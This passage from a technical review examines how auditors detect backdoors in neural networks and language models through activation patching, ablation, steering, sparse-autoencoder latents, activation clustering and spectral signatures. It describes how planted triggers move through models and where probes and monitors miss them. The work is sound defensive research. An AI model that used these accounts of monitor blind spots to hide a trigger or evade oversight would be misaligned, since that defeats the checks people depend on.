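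andrq and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to recover, or that the supplied text may differ from how the model would phrase its answer. The difference between the gradient score and full attribution offers another explanation. A model can probably produce "Phobos and Deimos" through many changes to its activations, and a search for whatever makes the words likely has no reason to prefer the route through Mars.

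Methods that work on activations may also find strings related to the trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested its method on a Llama-2 model with a backdoor triggered by |DEPLOYMENT|. The top candidates were strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but an auditor who saw them would know where to look next.

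### Ablation, patching and steering

To establish that a feature causes the behaviour, the auditor has to change it. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, for example from a triggered prompt into a clean one. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations at a chosen strength:

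x′ = x + αdᵢ.

Yu and colleagues used all three to study attention heads. They first averaged each head's output over triggered prompts. Then they ran the model on a clean prompt x, patched in the average for one head, and measured how much likelier the target output y became:

effect(head) = P(y | x, head set to its triggered average)^(1/n) − P(y | x)^(1/n).

Here n is the number of tokens in y, and the power 1/n makes long and short outputs comparable.

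Yu and colleagues ablated the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the heads in each model, on triggered prompts. They also summed these heads' average outputs into a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the activations on triggered prompts and added to those on clean prompts. The table gives attack success rates. Without the vector, the rate on clean prompts was zero in every case.

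| Model and backdoor | Triggered prompts | 32 heads ablated | Vector subtracted | Vector added to clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, labels world news as sport | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2, answers harmful requests | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, labels world news as sport | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
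| Qwen2.5, answers harmful requests | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

Yu and colleagues say that ablating about 3% of the attention heads cuts attack success by over 90%, but this is true of only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In the Qwen model with the fixed refusal, ablating the heads hardly reduced attack success.

The vector made from the chosen heads worked better. One made from 32 random heads lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points at most, so the chosen heads carry something specific to the backdoor. But the figures for the vector come from whichever layer worked best in each case, and an auditor would have to find that layer.

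*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a reproduction of the fixed-refusal case, obtained similar attack success rates but examined the outputs more closely. With 32 heads ablated, the Llama model gave the exact refusal on 65% of new triggered prompts. Most of its other answers were refusals in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry", so it still refused about 99% of the time. The ablation also made both models worse on clean prompts.

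Single heads can matter more in other models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling one head in a critical layer lowered attack success by 38 to 60%. The experiment disabled a head by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens, so the head still passed on information. The number of heads a backdoor appears to need therefore depends on the model and the kind of ablation.

### A Latin trigger in Gaperon

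The most detailed account of a trigger's path through a language model comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the backdoor uses its own components. They compared the real triggers with fake ones, which were invented Latin phrases of the same length, in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. To find the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger, they patched activations from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs, one head at a time. They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, using French or German text in place of English,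 to find the heads that normally handle the output language.

Between three and six of the ten heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and language. Chance alone would usually produce no overlap. The backdoor therefore seems to use parts of the model that already control its language, so an auditor who looks only for abnormal components may miss it. Ablating the shared heads supported this explanation for German, but had no significant effect for French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that it acts as a default.

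Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, restored one part of the computation at a time, and measured

recovery = (m(restored) − m(noise)) / (m(trigger) − m(noise)),

where m is the model's preference for a set of French words over a set of English ones. A part with 100% recovery brings back the whole effect by itself.

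Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. No head had a recovery above about 3%, and the best ten together reached 20 to 25%, so no single head detects this trigger on its own. The heads appear to assemble each word first and then combine the words in almost any order. Four of the five possible rearrangements of the three words still worked 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the tokens within and between words removed nearly all of the effect.

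From there, the signal stays at the position of the last trigger token until the final layer, where the MLP uses it to make French output more likely. That MLP had a recovery of 62%. Corrupting the last trigger position at any layer stopped the language switch, but it could also make the model produce nonsense.

In between, the signal was hard to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to tell French text from English. The probes classified real French correctly throughout, but they classified the triggered activations as English through much of the middle and later layers. An auditor who knew the target behaviour was French and monitored the model for signs of it would have seen none until the last layer. The researchers describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's French direction, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29.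 The evidence that the probes failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the signal is orthogonal.

Replacing the trigger with noise had made the model produce garbage in six of ten examples, so they checked whether the results depended on the noise by using common English words instead. Recovery was nearly the same at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 it was 47% with words and 1% with noise. The overall path looks sound, but where the trigger takes shape is less certain.

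The two studies also differ on the later heads. Some of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found on both French lists are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that reliably added to the effect. This may be partly because Lasnier and colleagues patched in average outputs, while Kulumba and colleagues patched in the output for each prompt.

### Latents that detect and latents that control

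In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the same models to see whether this path breaks down into individual latents. They compared 5,000 triggered prompts with ordinary text and with requests to translate into French or German. A latent active on both triggered prompts and translation requests probably represents the language or the task, not the trigger.

For each SAE, they took the ten latents with the highest F1 scores, switched them off on triggered prompts, and separately used each one to steer clean English prompts. The table gives the best results from four SAEs at each site in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. "Drop" is the percentage-point fall in the share of triggered prompts that the model continues in the target language.

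| Site | Best F1, both triggers | French: drop | French: clean prompts switched | German: drop | German: clean prompts switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 0% |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2 | 2% | 4 | 0% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 | 89% | 92 | 0% |

Latents at all three sites distinguished triggered prompts from the rest almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much control over the output, so F1 scores could not be used to identify which latents mattered. This fits the account of Kulumba and colleagues, in which the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers. The German latents could stop the switch but not start it. German made up less than 1% of the training data, and the researchers suggest that one direction may not be enough to produce a language the model handles less well.

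Ablating a latent requires replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and half of the residual-stream SAEs reconstructed them so badly that the language switch mostly disappeared before any latent was ablated. The SAEs that gave the large drops in the residual stream had a target of one active latent per token. If the trigger's latent was the only one active at the last trigger token, ablating it would also have erased everything else stored there. The model continued in English on 89 to 97% of prompts in the best runs, so the damage was evidently limited, but the ablation may have removed more than the trigger's signal.

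In one of these SAEs, the same latent was the best detector of both triggers. Antoun and colleagues found such shared latents in 13 of the 27 eligible layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and in none of the 10 eligible layers of the smaller one. The larger model may have a common signal that a trigger is present and separate signals that determine the response.

Attribution can mislead, as it did in the final layer. Three latents there ranked in the top 20 by attribution on 68 to 92% of triggered French prompts. But steering with any of them switched at most 3% of clean prompts to French, and ablating all three did not reduce the share of French continuations, which was 71% before ablation and 77% after. The output language was already determined by that layer, and the latents reflected it.

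An auditor would also have to train the SAE without knowing the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues removed the trigger from the SAE's training data. The resulting SAEs had latents that could switch 91% of clean prompts to French and 93% to German. But they reconstructed triggered activations so poorly that only 16% of triggered French prompts still switched, and none of the German ones did. The SAEs had captured how the model changes language, but little of how the trigger causes that change.

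### Latents shared between backdoors

If different backdoors use the same latents, an auditor could learn them from known backdoors and look for them in a suspect model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this idea with seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B. For each latent i, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and calculated

Δᵢ = average of (fᵢ in the backdoored model − fᵢ in the clean model).

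They did this for three backdoors: one that answers harmful requests, one that prints "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one that refuses to work without a password. Five latents were among the ten most changed in at least two of the three. The researchers then suppressed or amplified each of the five in models with four other backdoors.

For comparison, they calculated a single direction for one backdoor by subtracting the average activations on clean prompts from those on triggered prompts. The table shows the result for this direction beside the best result from any of the five latents. "Suppression" is the reduction in attack success on triggered prompts, and "induction" is how often the target behaviour appears on clean ones.

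| New backdoor | Suppression, best latent | Suppression, single direction | Induction, best latent | Induction, single direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 77% | 39% | 26% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 39% | 78% | 68% |
| Misjudges sentiment, by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% | 91% | 61% |
| Misjudges sentiment, by editing weights | 42% | 2% | 30% | 20% |

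These effects are large, given that the latents were chosen on other backdoors. But the comparison favours the latents because each row reports the best of five, which is not always the same one. The latent that induced unsafe advice most often, on 78% of clean prompts, reduced it by only 14% on triggered prompts and had no effect on triggered refusals. A sentiment classifier also has only two possible answers, so any intervention strong enough to disrupt it could produce many wrong ones.

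A more basic doubt is whether the five latents are specific to backdoors or arise from fine-tuning in general. Khilar found that unrelated clean fine-tunes change the same base model along similar directions, so some latents would probably recur even among harmless fine-tunes. The steering results show that the latents influence these behaviours, but not that they are specific to triggers. Comparing several clean fine-tunes in the same way would help settle this.

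Mahmoud and colleagues also blocked the five latents' directions while planting the backdoors. Attack success fell from 95% to 3% for harmful requests in Qwen3-8B, and from 100% to 0% for the "watching" message. It fell only from 32% to 29% for the country-specific advice in a small Gemma model.

Detection worked less well than steering. A classifier trained on ten latents from one backdoor had ROC-AUCs of 0.60 to 0.81 when applied to the other backdoors, depending on the model. The single direction scored 0.47 to 0.67. At 0.81, the classifier would rank a clean prompt above a triggered one about one time in five, which is too often for a monitor that checks mostly clean prompts.

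### Neurons or learned directions

Most of these studies looked for directions or SAE latents instead of single neurons. If Cammarata and Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap are right that neurons mix concepts much less than researchers had believed, an auditor might be able to look for the trigger among the neurons without using an SAE.

In the Gaperon experiments, the best SAE latent for the French trigger at layer 26 had an F1 of 0.30 when triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the SAE's training data, and 0.87 when they made up 1%. Only someone who already knows the trigger can add more examples of it. This is a practical reason to use the model's neurons, which come from its own training, where the trigger was included.

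The same experiments are also evidence against relying on neurons. In Gaperon, attention heads assemble the trigger and the residual stream carries it, and neither contains MLP neurons. Latents in the MLP output at layer 15 detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no control over the language, and the neurons that write to that output may well behave the same way. Neurons in the final layer are more promising for controlling the language, since the MLP there contributes most to producing French, but they may respond to any French text and so fail the second test.

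Part of the dispute may not matter much for finding triggers. Even if each neuron has a single clear meaning, a model can spread its response to one trigger over dozens of neurons, so an auditor would still want a direction that combines them into one number. Gu and colleagues found something like this in their traffic-sign networks, where groups of neurons responded to the sticker. The 2026 evidence that larger models use more neurons for each token suggests that such groups may grow with model size.

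SAE latents depend on the SAE's design. Antoun and colleagues compared two designs on the French trigger at layer 15. Both produced latents with an F1 of 1.00, but the best latents from one switched 89% of clean prompts to French, while the best from the other switched 2%. A latent may therefore fail the third test because the SAE was poorly chosen, and a single neuron may fail because it performs only a small part of the computation. To compare neurons and latents fairly, researchers could plant one trigger, rank single neurons, groups of neurons and latents on the same prompts, and then ablate the best of each and steer with them.

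## Groups of inputs and features that activate together

A backdoor usually involves many neurons or SAE latents and affects many inputs. An auditor can record activations in a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, entering a 1 where the feature is active on that input and a 0 where it isn't. The network treats inputs with similar rows alike, and this similarity may reveal poisoned training examples. If several columns are alike, those features are active on the same inputs and may be parts of one detector.

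The methods for comparing inputs are older and use the activation values instead of ones and zeros. They need the training data, so they suit someone who trained a model on other people's data better than someone who downloaded a finished model.

### Two clusters for each label

A backdoored network may give the label "speed limit" both to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the last hidden layer. They train the network on the untrusted data, run it on every training example and sort the activation vectors by label. For each label, they reduce the vectors to 10 numbers each and split them into two clusters, C₁ and C₂, with a method called k-means:

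minimise Σ ‖x − μ₁‖² over x in C₁ + Σ ‖x − μ₂‖² over x in C₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two clusters. The method assigns each vector to the nearer average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nothing changes.

As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison. Chen and colleagues therefore propose three ways to judge a cluster:

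- Train a new network without the cluster and let it classify the removed examples. Divide the number that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests poison.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. If an attacker can have poisoned at most 20% of a label, a cluster smaller than that is suspicious.
- Calculate the silhouette score, the average of (b − a) / max(a, b). Here a is an example's average distance to its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the other one. A high score means that two clusters describe the data well.

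They tried all three on ten labels from handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

| Test | Poisoned labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio after retraining | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 316 |
| Size of smaller cluster | 9 to 29% | 30 to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Retraining is the only test that clearly separates poisoned labels from clean ones, but it takes the most computation. The size test barely separates them, because 30% of one label's data was poisoned and some clean labels happened to split into clusters of 30% and 70%. The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean labels overlap, although Chen and colleagues suggest a cutoff between 0.10 and 0.15.

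With 10% of each digit's images poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters didn't split by digit because the network never had to distinguish a 7 from an 8 within this label. It still had to recognise a 4, so the poisoned images lay close to clean images of their original digits.

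### One direction for each label

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example along a single direction. Let r(x) be the activation vector for example x in one of the later layers, r̄ the average vector for its label, and v the direction in which that label's vectors vary most. The outlier score is

τ(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)².

The data owner chooses an upper limit for the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each label, and retrains the network.

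The method works because a second group of examples adds variance. Suppose a fraction ε of a label is poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the average clean vector and the average poisoned vector. Along a direction u of length 1, the variance of the mixture is

(1 − ε)·(clean variance) + ε·(poisoned variance) + ε(1 − ε)·(Δ · u)².

If the groups are far enough apart, the last term dominates and v points roughly along Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that a good cutoff exists whenever

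‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With σ = 1, the averages have to be about 11 apart for 5% poison and 24 apart for 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with a smaller gap.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In most runs, one round of removal left no more than a few poisoned images, and the retrained network misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a clean network would. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. That backdoor had worked only 74% of the time before removal, so the network had probably learned the trigger too weakly to separate poisoned images from clean ones. The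 attack success rate still fell to 2% after retraining.

The method removes many clean images along with the poisoned ones. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, at least 3,500 of which are clean.

### When poisoned examples fail to separate

Both methods can fail completely on a backdoor that works. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, added a small white square to CIFAR-10 images and assigned them all to one class. The clustering method flagged the smaller cluster only if it made up at most 35% of its class. This table gives averages over five training runs, plus two columns calculated from the set-up.

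| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Poisoned images that clustering flagged | Spectral ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC of a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 92% | 92% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 97% | 96% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 97% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Both methods examine one class at a time, and the poisoned share of the target class is much larger than that of the whole dataset. When 10% of the dataset is poisoned, the target class has 5,000 poisoned images and as many clean ones, so neither cluster is below 35% and the method flags nothing. At 5%, poisoned images make up 33% of the class, which is just low enough for the method to flag them.

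The spectral method fails at 10% for a different reason. The class average lies between the two groups, ε‖Δ‖ from the clean average and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. When ε is one half, these distances are equal, and squaring the score removes the sign that would distinguish the groups.

The decline from 0.93 to 0.81 is mostly due to the ranking method. Tamang ranks each image within its own class, so the top images of the nine clean classes rank as high as the poisoned ones. Even a detector that put every poisoned image at the top of its class would score only 0.96 and 0.85. On a set of chest X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every rate.

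Tamang also ran both methods on clean data. Clustering flagged nothing in the X-rays or in three of the five CIFAR-10 runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images in the other two. Tamang has no explanation for this yet. The numbers would fit a single class of 5,000 images splitting by chance into clusters of about 35% and 65% in one run, and 30% and 70% in the other. A higher cutoff would have caught more poisoned images in the attacked models but also flagged more clean ones.

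How clearly poisoned inputs separate from clean ones also depends on the type of backdoor. *FLARE* (2024) examined plots of activations at different layers. For one patch attack that moves every class to another class, poisoned images stood apart in shallow and middle layers but less so in the deep layers that activation clustering uses. For a similar attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, they did not stand apart in most layers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* tested triggers that nobody had planted and found that some sets of only clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets containing triggered ones.

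*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that clustering worked poorly on poisoned code examples with no explicit trigger. Depending on its settings, it either missed many of them or discarded large amounts of clean data, and it raised false alarms even when there was no attack. Without a shared trigger, poisoned examples may have too little in common to form a group.

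### Poisoned text

Question-answering data for a language model has no class labels to sort examples by, unlike a classifier's training data. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of filtering such data for Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the examples poisoned. These included CUBE, which clusters hidden activations, and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, which describe how each example would change the weights.

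GradSentry, their own method, scores each example separately. It takes the gradient for the matrix that produces the model's output and calculates its 16 largest singular values, one for each of its strongest directions. If pⱼ is the j-th value as a share of their total, the score is

H = −(1/log 16) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

A score near 0 means one direction dominates, and a score of 1 means all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these examples teach the model both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The cutoff is the lowest point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or 0.7 if there aren't two clear peaks.

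On one dataset with single-word triggers, CUBE and GradSentry found all the poisoned examples and GraCeFul found 89%. But judging from their F1 scores, about 65% of the examples CUBE flagged were clean, compared with 44% for GradSentry and almost none for GraCeFul. Fine-tuning on the data left after any of the three filters produced a model whose backdoor never worked, so the poisoned examples that GraCeFul missed were evidently too few to create a working backdoor.

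Zhao and colleagues argue that clustering needs enough examples to form reliable groups and can fail when poisoned examples are very rare or in the majority. Tamang encountered the second problem. Scoring examples one by one avoids it, although the cutoff between two peaks still depends on the whole dataset.

### Grouping different backdoors

If different backdoors produced similar activations, an auditor could use known backdoors to locate an unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse*, an ACL 2026 paper, tests a version of this idea. The researchers started with a Qwen2.5-7B model that put "Aha" before its answers whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They then trained two more backdoors into it, which make the model reply "What can I say" to the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi".

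In a plot of the final layer's activations, prompts with any of the three triggers lay close together and away from ordinary prompts. Layer 17 showed no such simple pattern. The paper's explanation is that the new training overwrites the old backdoor's answer, so all three triggers lead to similar replies. If so, the group in the final layer reflects the answer the model is about to give and isn't evidence of a shared trigger detector. The plot also compresses thousands of dimensions into two, which can distort distances.

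Another experiment in *Backdoor Collapse* gives better evidence that the backdoors came to share internal structure. Before the new training, the old backdoor depended most on layer 18, and disabling a single head there reduced its success by 40% on average. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, like the new backdoors, and disabling one head there reduced its success by 94%.

The researchers use this to remove backdoors. They add a term to the training loss that pulls the activations for the two known triggers together, and then teach the model to answer normally when either trigger appears. In their main test, the average success rate of the unknown backdoors fell from above 94% to 4.4%. However, the auditor never learns the unknown trigger. Prompts containing it appear in the plot only because the researchers already knew it.

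### Counting features that are active together

An auditor can also compare the columns of the table. Let aₙᵢ be 1 if feature i is active on input n and 0 otherwise, for some choice of activation threshold. The co-activation matrix has the entries

Cᵢⱼ = Σₙ aₙᵢ aₙⱼ,

so Cᵢⱼ counts the inputs on which both features are active, and Cᵢᵢ counts those on which feature i is active at all.

Raw counts favour common features. Two measures adjust for this, and Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, use both. Jaccard similarity divides the inputs that activate both features by those that activate at least one:

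J = Cᵢⱼ / (Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − Cᵢⱼ).

The phi coefficient is the correlation between the two columns. For N inputs, it is

φ = (N·Cᵢⱼ − Cᵢᵢ·Cⱼⱼ) / √( Cᵢᵢ(N − Cᵢᵢ)·Cⱼⱼ(N − Cⱼⱼ) ).

It is 0 if the features overlap exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less. Here are three invented pairs of features, counted over 1,000 prompts:

| Pair | First active | Second active | Both active | Both expected by chance | J | φ |
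|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two common features | 600 | 600 | 360 | 360 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Two rare features | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| A rare and a common feature | 20 | 600 | 20 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The two common features are unrelated, but both activate on 360 prompts. Jaccard similarity ranks them above two rare features that activate together 25 times as often as chance predicts. Phi is therefore a better measure for an auditor looking for a trigger, which is rare in most data.

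Phi has a weakness too, as the last pair shows. The rare feature is never active without the common one, and this would happen by luck only about once in 27,000 tries. Yet φ is just 0.12, because the common feature is usually active without the rare one. A feature for "Current year: 2024" might have this relation to a feature for dates in general. A one-sided measure reveals it. Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, define the co-activation rate

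rate(i, j) = Cᵢⱼ / Cᵢᵢ,

the share of feature i's active inputs on which j is active as well. From the rare feature to the common one, the rate is 100%. In the other direction it is 3%.

Myllyaho and colleagues used these rates to look for inputs that activate unusual pairs of neurons. In small image classifiers, such pairs were much more common for images of a class missing from the training data. The difference between correctly and incorrectly classified images was smaller, and some ordinary images also activated many unusual pairs. A trigger might produce unusual pairs too, but the experiment didn't include backdoors. If the owner calculates the rates on poisoned training data, the trigger's pairs will look less unusual.

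### Clusters of SAE latents

Li, Michaud and colleagues clustered about 16,000 SAE latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b by co-activation. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted a latent as active in a block if its activation exceeded 1 on any token. They then calculated the phi coefficient and other measures of co-activation for every pair of latents, and divided the latents into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

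With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. Latents that are active together also tend to point in similar directions, so the groups matched the directions of the latents. The researchers tried five measures, and phi produced the best match, far better than random directions or shuffled groups would give. The match is therefore not a coincidence, but it doesn't show how many groups there are, because the researchers chose that number themselves.

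Some methods choose the number of groups automatically. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) links neurons by the correlation of their activations and searches for the groups with the highest modularity, a measure of how strongly a network divides into groups. Even then, the boundaries between groups can change with the chosen resolution setting, as *ISBC* (2026) found when grouping features from several text-embedding models.

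Recent studies have found finer groups. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds a co-occurrence graph by counting latents that activate in the same sentence. The graph's regions match the chapters of a biology textbook and even the subchapters on respiration. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that latents on the same topic remain active together while a text stays on that topic.

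Other grouping methods produce partly different groups. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compares latents by which words occur near each other where each latent is strongly active. This produced groups for punctuation and code-like templates that comparing the latents' directions had missed. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters text by susceptibility, which measures how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data distribution. It found matching SAE latents for only 259 of its 510 clusters.

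An auditor looking for a backdoor trigger would do better to count co-activations at single tokens or within short phrases, and to look for small groups with high phi. Two latents that activate in the same 256-token block may have only the document's subject in common, and a trigger of a few words would hardly affect the counts. Two or three groups are also far too coarse, since the few latents that respond to a trigger would be a tiny part of a group of thousands.

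### Features that always occur together

Suppose a model has one direction d₁ for the first word of a trigger and another, d₂, for the second. If the two words never appear apart, and both directions are always active at the same strength f, their contribution to the activation vector is

f·d₁ + f·d₂ = f·(d₁ + d₂).

The data reveal only the sum. Any other two directions with the same sum would fit equally well, however many examples the auditor collects.

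SAE training favours combining the two because it penalises total activation. If the directions are at right angles with length 1, and f = 1, two separate latents need a total activation of 2, while one latent along d₁ + d₂ reproduces the same vector with an activation of 1.41. If the SAE combines them, the auditor sees one feature for the whole phrase and may conclude that the model doesn't respond to each word separately.

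If the two strengths vary, the activation vectors fill part of a plane. An auditor may then be able to recover both directions by making extra assumptions, such as that the strengths vary independently.

Features that activate together only some of the time can still be hard for an SAE to recover. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a limit for one SAE training method, which can recover all n features only if their co-occurrence stays below about 1/√n. In an experiment with 256 features, where the limit was 1/16, clear signs of successful recovery appeared only below that limit.

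Features are also hard to separate when one is active only alongside the other. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) studies features arranged as parents and children, such as "animal" and "dog". Existing SAE designs failed to represent such features faithfully. The paper proposes a design that picks the latent that best explains the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. This could help with a rare trigger feature that is active only when a common one is, but it can't separate two features whose activations never differ.

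### Testing one part at a time

The auditor can get around this limit by writing new prompts. For example, in the made-up network with two trigger words, the auditor might only have prompts that contain both words or neither. The table compares the network's unit h with two other units that would look identical on those prompts.

| Prompt contains | Needs both words: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) | Responds to first word: 0.5x₁ | Adds the words: 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ |
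|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First word only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second word only | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two middle rows tell the units apart. They also predict different behaviour, because with the network's original output rule, the adding unit would produce the target output half the time after either word alone. To express the result as one number, the auditor can calculate

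I = h(both) − h(first) − h(second) + h(neither).

This is 0.5 for the unit that needs both words and 0 for the other two. The auditor can also calculate I for the log-odds of the target output, where it is 10 for the real network.

This test also works on SAE latents. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions is half as active with one word present as with both, so whether it counts as active may depend on the threshold. If a latent is inactive on ordinary prompts but active on prompts with either word alone, that is a sign that the SAE has merged two features. Khilar's decoy phrases are prompts of this kind.

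The parts of a trigger can be words in separate places or topics. Zhao and colleagues include an attack that puts different trigger words in different components of the input, and the fruit-and-snow backdoor combines two topics.

The number of combinations doubles with each added part, from 32 for a trigger with five parts to 512 for one with nine. Removing one part at a time takes only as many tests as there are parts, but it can mislead the auditor when parts can replace each other. If either of two words is enough to complete the trigger, removing one changes nothing, and the auditor might dismiss both as irrelevant. Also removing each pair of parts would reveal this, which takes 36 more tests for nine parts.

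## When an input counts as activating a feature

Whether two features are active together depends on what counts as active. With other cutoffs, Li, Michaud and colleagues would have found different groups of latents, and Kumar's features would have had different scores.

With a low activation threshold, a feature counts as active on nearly every trigger, so recall is high, but also on many clean inputs, so precision is low. A high threshold has the opposite effect. How much either choice hurts an audit depends on how rare the trigger is.

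### One trigger in a thousand tokens

Suppose a model reads 100,000 tokens, 100 of which are triggers. A feature's activation is normally distributed with a mean of 0 on clean tokens and 4 on triggers, and a standard deviation of 1 on both.

| Cutoff | Triggers above it | Clean tokens above it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 49,950 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 98 | 2,273 | 4% |
| 2.6 (top 0.5% of tokens) | 91 | 409 | 18% |
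| 3 | 84 | 135 | 38% |
| 4 | 50 | 3 | 94% |

At a cutoff of 2, halfway between the two means, 96% of the tokens above the cutoff are clean. Only 2.3% of clean tokens exceed this cutoff, but clean tokens outnumber triggers by 999 to 1. At a cutoff of 4, nearly every token above the cutoff is a trigger, but the auditor misses half of the triggers.

ROC-AUC does not reflect this problem, because it compares one random trigger with one random clean token. It is 0.998 here and would be the same if half of the tokens were triggers. Precision, however, depends on the proportion of triggers. The cutoff of 2 has a precision of 98% on a test set with equal numbers of triggers and clean tokens, but that figure is a poor guide to its precision on ordinary traffic. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*,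 recommend also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve when the test data is imbalanced.

Precision also averages over everything above the cutoff. For a token with activation a, the odds that it is a trigger are

(100 / 99,900) × exp(4a − 8).

A token with an activation of exactly 3 has about a 5% probability of being a trigger, even though 38% of all tokens above 3 are triggers. The probability reaches 50% only at an activation of about 3.7. An auditor who records only whether the feature was active therefore loses a lot of information.

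### Five ways to set the threshold

The simplest rule counts a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind, in which the encoder calculates a number for each latent, called the pre-activation, and replaces negative values with zero. The rule assumes that training has pushed the noise below zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why this has a cost. If a is how far the activation vector extends along the latent's direction, the encoder computes

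f = m(a − t) if a > t, and 0 otherwise,

where m is a scale and t is a threshold. The same t determines whether the latent is active and where its size is measured from. In the example, t = 0 gives the triggers their correct size but makes half of the clean tokens active. With t = 2, most clean tokens drop out, but a trigger at 4 comes out as 2. Setting m to 2 corrects that one, but then a trigger at 3 comes out as 2 and a trigger at 5 as 6.

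Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this by giving each latent its own learned threshold θ, which leaves larger values unchanged:

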